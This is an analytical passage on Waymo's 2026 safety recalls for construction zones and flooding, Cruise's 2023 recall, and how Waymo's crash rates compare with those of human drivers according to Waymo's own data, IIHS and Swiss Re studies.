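In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two sets of events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added "operational mitigations" that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

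The company's first response did not prevent a similar failure a month later, so its second was more thorough. Engineers changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it detects that it may already be in one. The company also let remote assistants do more for a car that has entered a zone. These last two measures are sensible because they don't assume that the car will always notice the closure in time. Every car had the new software by 29 June, yet California imposed its freeway ban in November.

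The situation was foreseeable, because road agencies close freeway lanes for work every night and Waymo described the Phoenix closures as "pre-planned". Waymo also lists affected software going back to March 2022, so the problem looks more like a gap it had never closed than a side effect of one update.

The flooding recall of May 2026 covers 3,791 cars. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The perception software had detected that the water might be impassable, but on faster roads the driving software could respond by slowing without stopping. Floods are foreseeable, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a car to enter water that it has detected as potentially impassable.

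On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving on roads and in weather with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing the software repair when it filed the recall. Restricting the cars first was right, because a restriction takes effect as soon as the company imposes it, whereas a new release may not work. Waymo also restricted freeway driving, but it refused to pause during the school bus hours that the district had supplied. It may have refused because stopping for eight hours a day would have meant losing far more rides than avoiding flooded roads did, but that doesn't justify the decision.

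In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls on the same day, one over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and the other over how they responded to people directing traffic by hand. The freeway problem had come up twice before, and by January Fox 7 Austin had mentioned police concerns about hand signals.

Waymo has not said whether its test library included any of these situations beforehand. None fits the published collision avoidance tests, in which someone else always starts the emergency, because a car that enters a closed lane or a flood creates the danger itself. Waymo needs other tests for such cases and has published much less about those tests.

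EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo would welcome more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. This is reasonable, because the rules assume a defective part that can be permanently replaced. A better rule for software would require companies to report how often the fault recurs per encounter for at least a year after the repair.

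### Cruise's recall

Cruise issued its November 2023 recall because of a single severe crash, in which one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, rather than because of repeated violations without injuries. Cruise had to report the crash under the Standing General Order. The new software was supposed to keep the car still after that kind of crash instead of having it pull over.

Mandatory reporting still depended on the company's honesty. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and it later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty. California had by then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never carried passengers without a driver again, so its fix, unlike Waymo's, was never tested in driverless service. The suspension protected the public without requiring anyone to judge whether the new software worked.

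### CNN's investigation

Journalists have collected many of the events that crash reports omit. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation based on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. CNN found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, drove into flooded streets or got in the way of emergency crews. Austin officials said the cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. In another case, a passenger escaped through a window after a car drove into floodwater.

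Some problems involved no driving error. San Francisco officials told CNN that stalled cars often need police help. Waymo's staff have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who did not get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep.

Waymo replied that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, that it has more than halved its emergency calls about passengers, and that it is working on the problems that cities and regulators raise. The first claim is surely true, because the company was giving over half a million rides a week, and hundreds of incidents over any long period would be a very low rate. But CNN could only count incidents that someone had complained about, filmed or recorded, and a low average is not very reassuring if the cars keep making the same mistake at school buses and closed lanes. CNN's collection is useful as a list of faults to test for, but it can't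 be used to estimate how common they are.

Lawmakers in Arizona proposed a way to get better figures, by requiring companies to report near misses to regulators. The bill did not pass.

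## What the crash record shows

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and researchers outside the company found a similar result using federal crash reports. The evidence is much weaker on deaths and on other companies, and it doesn't show how much simulation or remote assistance contributed to the lower crash rate.

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company also estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both Waymo's crash count and the human estimate include crashes that someone else caused.

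| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Rates per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 v 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 v 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 v 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 0.03 v 0.34 | 93% | 84–97% |
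| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 0.03 v 0.24 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 0.03 v 0.16 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the rates, percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars on a chart, so the intervals in the table are calculated from the counts instead. Some percentages don't match the counts exactly because of rounding.

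### Working out one interval

Waymo had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58. The rate ratio is therefore 3/58, or 0.052, a reduction of 95%.

With only three crashes, the fleet could have been lucky. A fleet that averaged 8.77 such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 0.62 would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these two limits by 58 gives rate ratios of 0.151 and 0.011, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The human rate adds almost no sampling uncertainty because it is based on billions of miles.

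The interval accounts only for chance, and with three crashes, the result depends heavily on how Waymo counts them. Waymo includes a crash in this category if its report to NHTSA alleges a serious injury or a death and the police report confirms one. When Waymo can't get the police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown". Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

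The reported reduction in serious crashes has risen with each recent edition. In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, Hawkins reported a 92% reduction, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million miles. Both figures and the earlier one are consistent with the same three crashes. If the count is complete, Waymo drove the latest 100 million miles without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 21. But police reports are most likely to be missing for the most recent crashes, so the next few editions will be a better guide. The reductions in airbag and injury crashes, which are based on many more crashes, were 82% in both the March and June data.

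### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order requires. For human drivers, it takes crash counts from state police records and mileage from state estimates for the same counties. Waymo excludes freeways and counts only passenger vehicles.

Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles there should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. Waymo does this calculation using many small areas of each city.

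The human benchmark for injury crashes varies greatly by city. It is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco has 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes, so the overall result depends heavily on that city's benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco, 71% below in Phoenix and 65% below in Los Angeles. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 73%.

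The adjustment does not account for time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash if they drove the same hours. Quartz (2026) describes the comparison as one with people driving "identical routes", which makes the two groups sound more closely matched than they are.

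Waymo also has to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably understates its reductions in those categories.

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers must also count the same thing for both. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the right benchmark. Using the crash rate would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched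 its car or the car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

Comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with police records would be unfair to Waymo, because its reports include minor collisions that few people would call the police about. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

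### Checks by other researchers

Kusano and other Waymo researchers developed this method in peer-reviewed papers. In 2024 they reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Peer review gives some assurance about the method, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the calculation, but the company is still evaluating its own cars.

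The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal reports on driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

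Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's 64 crashes, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. For injury crashes, the institute found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

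The result depends partly on which crashes seem worth reporting. In the single-author preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model apply written rules to similar crashes and classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, it would have about 79 crashes and a reduction of 61%, so the conclusion would still hold.

IIHS relied on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage, and Waymo lists the institute's chief research officer among its "Safety Research Partners". But the institute chose its own rules for counting crashes, which removes much of the worry that Waymo picked the most flattering ones.

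The two analyses differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. They cover different years and outcomes, and Waymo's advantage is generally smaller when the count includes minor damage. But the gap is still wide, and San Francisco accounts for over half of the expected injury crashes in Waymo's analysis, so outside researchers should examine its benchmark for that city first. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than the human rate, but from a small sample. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles there.

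### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on a comparison that uses third-party liability claims rather than police reports. In such a claim, someone asks another vehicle's insurer to pay for damage or injury. The insurer of a car hit from behind is unlikely to receive one, so claims come closer than crash counts to measuring the harm a driver is responsible for.

The first study, published in 2024, covered 3.8 million miles. It found 76% fewer property claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. According to Waymo's website, this study is still in peer review.

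Waymo's cars are newer and better equipped than the average car, but this explains little of their advantage. Compared only with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, they still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Those newer vehicles had roughly 15% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general. The comparison doesn't separately test whether a company maintains its cars better than private owners do.

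### Which crashes remain

Waymo's advantage is largest in crashes that drivers tend to cause by breaking a rule or losing control. At intersections, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles, while Waymo had 15. In single-vehicle crashes, the figures were 72 and 2. Jang found the same pattern across companies. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes during left turns across oncoming traffic made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

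The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, from an expected 169 to 88, and these crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang examined, the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it. Human drivers hit other vehicles from behind as often as they are hit.

If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, the Waymo car was at the back in about 10 and at the front in about 78. Human drivers would have been at the front in about 85. These estimates are rough because Jang's figures cover several companies and end in 2024, but they suggest that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind nearly as often as they hit anyone else's. The improvement comes almost entirely from Waymo's cars rarely hitting the vehicle ahead.

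Waymo's simulated collision avoidance tests leave out impacts to the rear of the car, which are now probably the most common kind of injury crash in the fleet. A car that braked needlessly could pass those tests and still cause more of these crashes. Jang found no sign that driverless cars cause them by stopping at unusual moments, but the federal reports contain only limited detail about how the cars were moving.

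### Is the average driver a fair rival?

Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Jacobs notes that this makes it easier to beat than a benchmark of attentive, sober drivers. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its service's current effect on road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The objection matters for some purposes, but even if removing the worst drivers halved the human crash rate, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones.

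Street speeds are a more serious problem. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, according to Jacobs, compared with 8% of human crashes. Leaving out freeways doesn't correct for this, because the comparison still includes 45 mph main roads. Waymo's adjustment for location helps only where slow and fast streets are in different areas. Slow streets produce milder crashes, so some of the reduction in serious injuries may come from the routes rather than the driving. Passengers and pedestrians benefit either way, but Waymo's cars might lose part of their advantage if they began using faster roads.

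Jang also found that nobody was aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, which left fewer people to injure. Someone was hurt in 14% of crashes with an empty driverless car, 44% of crashes with an occupied one, and 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

Even if Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often as its occupied ones, the total number of injury crashes would have been 285 instead of 183, about 56% higher but still 72% below the human figure. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, which is good evidence that the drop in injury crashes isn't just due to empty cars.

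Airbag data also don't account for empty driving. A privately driven car always carries at least its driver, but nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no passenger. If the same were true everywhere, Waymo would drive about 1.9 miles for each mile with a passenger, and its injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be about 66% below the human rate per vehicle mile. Taxis and Ubers also drive empty for part of the day, so this adjustment makes most sense for trips that replace a private car.

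Finally, crash rates leave out the traffic violations, near misses and blocked roads that companies need not report. Waymo argues that safety research should concentrate on crashes that injure people, and its figures include collisions where someone hits a stopped Waymo car. But if an ambulance arrives late because a robotaxi is in the way, the patient will not appear in the crash data. A low crash rate is therefore weak evidence about these other risks, although it is strong evidence about collisions.

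### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo still has too few miles to compare deaths separately, so it counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. It also argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal collisions, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction. This and the large drop in serious injuries make a lower death rate likely. But three crashes are too few to show whether a fleet that causes fewer serious injuries might kill people in unusual ways, such as by dragging someone a car has hit.

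### Why other companies can't be compared

American companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS found that only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage, so it could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 89 crashes that were likely reportable, including those with an operator aboard. Cruise had 50, Zoox had 10 and all other companies together had 10. Without the mileage, a low total could mean safe cars or little driving.

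The study ends before Tesla began its robotaxi service, and without a count of driverless miles, crash reports can't show whether Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's. The American reporting system doesn't cover Baidu's cars in China. The crash rates of Tesla, Baidu and Zoox are unknown.

Federal crash counts are easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searches the 2021–2024 reports for cars with no operator gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Counts of towed cars can also mislead, because companies often tow a lightly damaged robotaxi that can't resume driving by itself. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Requiring companies to report driverless miles each month would be a cheap improvement.

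An older comparison shows why each company needs its own figures. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, used mileage that Waymo and Cruise reported in California. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The samples were small, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. But Cruise also had remote staff, so having them was not enough to produce a low crash rate.

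### What simulation and remote help contributed

Waymo's crash rate reflects the combined effect of its sensors, software, choice of streets, testing and remote assistance. Waymo says that remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to grow safely. That is plausible, but none of these studies measures how much remote assistance or simulation contributed. None of them compares the crash rate that a simulator predicted for a software release with the rate that followed.

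Waymo could make that comparison because predicted collision risk is one of its release criteria. It presumably does so internally, but it publishes only the crash data.

The old Phoenix results allow a crude version of the check. Schwall and colleagues counted eight crashes with an airbag deployment over 6.1 million miles, five of them simulated, which is a rate of 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix have since had 0.30 per million miles, less than a quarter of that rate.

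So large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The software may have improved greatly, the simulator may have been too pessimistic, or the newer driving may have been easier. So much changed between 2019 and 2026 that we can't tell which from the public figures. The early results do match Jang's later data in showing that the Waymo car rarely ran into the vehicle ahead. Schwall and colleagues found only one such collision, and it was simulated.

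In a proper test, Waymo would give a regulator its predictions before each release and later compare them with the crashes that followed. At 50 million miles a quarter and the present injury rate, the fleet would average about 34 injury crashes a quarter, and random variation would usually put the count between 23 and 46. Within a quarter, the regulator could tell if the true rate was twice the prediction, but not if it was 10% higher. The same check would take years for serious-injury crashes, which would happen about once every six months.

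Showing that simulation helps engineers choose better software would be harder. Waymo could take two releases that had passed its tests, install each on a randomly chosen half of the fleet, and see whether the one with the better simulated score had fewer crashes. Both would face much the same weather, streets and other drivers. But reliably detecting a 20% difference in injury crashes would take about a billion miles, or five years at the present pace. Engineers would have to use more common events, such as minor contacts, hard braking and traffic violations, and show separately that these events predict injuries well.

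An outside reviewer could test the scenario library more quickly by using real crashes. For each of the 183 injury crashes, the reviewer could check whether the library already contained a similar scene and what the software did in it. If the library had no similar scene for most of the crashes, Waymo would need to change how it chooses scenes. If it did have similar scenes and the simulated car avoided crashing in them, the problem would more likely be the simulator.

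Remote assistance poses a different problem, because cars request help in hard situations. They might crash more often after a request than at other times even if every answer made them safer, just as people who see a doctor are sicker on average than people who don't. Comparing crash rates on miles with and without help would therefore be misleading.

An experiment could avoid this, since Waymo says its cars sometimes ask for help they don't need. The company could leave a random sample of those requests unanswered, let the cars proceed, and compare violations, long stops and contacts over the next few minutes with those that follow answered requests. Withholding help from a car that needed it would be wrong, so the experiment would cover only the easier requests. For the harder ones, a second agent could answer the same question without the reply being sent to the car, and reviewers could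 later check both answers against the full recording. That would give an error rate for remote staff and catch mistakes like the one in Austin, which a crash count misses because nobody was hit.
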